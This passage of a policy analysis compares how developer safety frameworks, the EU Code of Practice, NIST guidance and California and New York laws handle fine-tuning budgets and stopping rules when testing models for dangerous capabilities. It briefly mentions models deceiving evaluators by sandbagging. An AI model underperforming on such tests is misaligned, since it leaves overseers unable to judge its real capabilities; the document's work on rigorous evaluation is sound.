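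SaferAI ranked OpenAI first for describing several elicitation strategies "with nuance and expertise". It found that Anthropic and Microsoft recognised the need to match realistic attackers but gave no quantitative details, and suggested that Microsoft could state how much compute it uses for fine-tuning. No policy states this amount, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer has done enough, even if it scores 90%.

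The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a vague policy may test more thoroughly than its score suggests. The scores also go out of date. SaferAI's quotations from Anthropic's policy match version 2.2. Version 3.4 would probably score much lower on matching attackers because it no longer includes that requirement. It would also lose marks on testing frequency because it no longer includes the fourfold compute trigger.

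Under SaferAI's weights, matching attackers' elicitation accounts for only 1.5% of a developer's total score. This is odd, because many of the other commitments take effect only if a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer with excellent safeguards for dangerous models might never apply them if its tests miss the danger.

Readers also cannot assume that outsiders have checked the methods. No policy scored above 25% for having independent experts review its evaluation protocols, and none of the developers promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference.

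### The European code

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must send their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

Of the official texts, the code has the most detailed provisions on elicitation. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The listed methods include fine-tuning, prompting, tools and extra inference compute. Where misuse is a concern, signatories' elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could manage. Signatories must also give their evaluation teams adequate compute, staff and engineering support, but the code has no figure for how much compute is adequate.

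Signatories must also define levels of risk in advance. METR quotes the requirements that these levels be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. When applying the levels, signatories must leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. The developer chooses the size of this margin, but unlike the informal forecasts in Anthropic's version 2.2, it should affect the decision about the model.

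A signatory could probably justify skipping fine-tuning for a closed model if it had good evidence that prompting matched what attackers could do. Skipping it would be harder to justify if the signatory considered theft of the weights realistic.

### American guidance and state laws

In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. NIST recommends that developers identify likely attackers, estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before developing it, and, when measuring those capabilities, account for how attackers might enhance the model. It does not recommend a particular fine-tuning budget or stopping rule.

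California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, they must describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" (as quoted by METR) for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to describe how they elicit those capabilities.

The law uses a compute threshold to define which models it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and RL. A developer's own fine-tuning therefore counts toward the threshold, but the law doesn't require the developer to fine-tune a model when testing it for dangerous capabilities.

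A developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A court could measure whether a developer had broken a promise to spend 1% of training compute on fine-tuning, but a breach of a promise to make "appropriate" efforts would be much harder to prove. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, although it also makes any precise promise more credible.

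New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly relies on developers' own frameworks. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to addressing fine-tuning. It would have required developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Later amendments made the act more like California's law.

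### The five answers

The table compares the main texts. "None" in the amount column means the text has no figure for fine-tuning, even if it includes other numbers.

| Text | Is fine-tuning required? | Whose resources must be matched? | Amount | Stopping rule for fine-tuning | Forecast of later gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes | Somebody who steals the model | Under 1% of training cost, as part of the threshold | None | Internal forecasts before each training run |
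| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Basic training only | Realistic attackers | None | None | Informal |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No | Not specified for tests | None | None | Not required |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Expected if the weights will be released | The adversary in the threat model | None | None | Not required, but results are a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No | Likely users of the model | None | None | Not required |
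| Microsoft, 2025 | One of the listed methods | Attackers in the threat model | None | None | Not required, but retests every six months |
| Meta, 2025 | No | A particular attacker's tools | None | None | Not required |
| Amazon, 2025 | No | Not specified | None | None | Not required |
| EU Code of Practice | One of the listed methods | Realistic attackers | None | None | Safety margin |
| NIST AI 800-1, draft | No (voluntary) | Likely attackers | None | None | Estimate before development |
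| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Not specified | None | None | Not required |

The differences matter most for a model near its threshold. In the invented example, the threshold is 65%, and the model scored 40% before fine-tuning and 55% when the fine-tuning budget ran out. Suppose the model cost $100 million to train, its weights are secret, and the evaluator spent $500,000 on fine-tuning.

Anthropic's 2023 rule would have required the developer to consider what up to $1 million of work could achieve. If each recent doubling of the budget had added about four points, spending another $500,000 would have brought the model to about 59%. The developer could have concluded that the model was below the threshold, but not with much confidence if the test had only 100 tasks.

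Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would have had to show that realistic attackers could not reach the threshold. It would probably have failed, because the curve was rising and the margin of error extended almost to 65%. It would then have had to treat the model as over the threshold. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework would have allowed a developer to skip the fine-tuning and report 40% as a lower bound. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company would have to publish its evidence and reasoning, but no particular score would be decisive.

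### When a developer may stop

None of these texts includes a condition for ending a fine-tuning run. The closest thing to a general standard comes from research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. Limited elicitation may be enough if the attackers are unsophisticated, but it needs to be more thorough if they are more capable.

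At a minimum, evaluators should keep improving the model's performance on development tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they should continue as long as any known approach would "predictably yield large performance improvements". This is close to METR's 2024 standard.

Such a standard would make it hard to leave out fine-tuning altogether, because fine-tuning is a known approach that brought large gains in many of the experiments on hidden abilities. A developer that had only prompted its model would have to explain why it didn't expect a similar gain. It could point to evidence such as OpenAI's small gains in cybersecurity, or it could run a short test.

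The standard is also difficult to enforce. "Large" and "predictably" are open to interpretation, and a developer with a release date has an incentive to interpret them in its own favor. Some people who find better methods may keep them secret, so a developer may honestly believe it has tried every known approach when an attacker has a better one.

### The case against fixed amounts

Anthropic had a good reason for dropping the 1% figure. The budget needed to reach a given score depends heavily on the method, and methods change quickly. In the experiment by Morris and colleagues, for example, RL needed far smaller updates than SFT. A budget that suits one method could be wasteful or far too small for another.

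A fixed share of training cost also has no consistent relationship to what an attacker can spend. A fixed dollar amount would avoid that problem, but the compute it could buy would change with GPU prices.

Developers could also game a published minimum. In SFT, they could meet a compute requirement by training on the same poor examples for longer. A requirement to use 1,000 demonstrations would encourage them to write the demonstrations hastily. A team might also stop once it reached the minimum, even if the score was still rising. Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests that a precise rule can make tests worse even when everyone tries to follow it in good faith.

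### The case for stating them

If a policy gives no numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has kept its promise to match realistic attackers. A developer that spends $500 on fine-tuning and one that spends $5 million could both claim to have kept it. SaferAI concludes that discretionary wording limits what regulators can verify, and that current policies work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold developers to account.

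Figures also make it easier to notice when a developer lowers its standards. A comparison of the first two versions of Anthropic's policy shows that the 1% figure was removed, and the company explained why. Anthropic later dropped the requirement for basic fine-tuning, but this is harder to spot because the changelog in version 3.4 doesn't list it. The changelog describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a summary elsewhere.

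*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, warns that evaluations with relatively trivial spending may systematically underestimate what well-funded attackers can do. It recommends that evaluators match their elicitation to a stated level of technical skill and register that choice in advance. To represent organised groups, it suggests tests in which several people divide the work over many sessions, since a test by one person may underestimate what a team could achieve.

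The objections apply mainly to a single amount that every developer would have to use for years, and are much weaker against a requirement to choose and disclose an amount for each evaluation. A developer could describe the attacker it has in mind, write down the fine-tuning budget and stopping rule before training starts, and later report how much it used. If methods improved, it could choose a different budget next time and explain the change. A developer could still satisfy such a rule with poor demonstrations, so it would also have to report how it checked their quality.

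If the details could help attackers, a developer could comply with such a rule by giving the details to a regulator or an outside reviewer and publishing only the total. Anthropic already plans to give its reviewers nearly unredacted Risk Reports when a review takes place. Adding the fine-tuning budget and learning curve to those reports would take very little work and would let the reviewers judge whether the company had stopped fine-tuning too soon.
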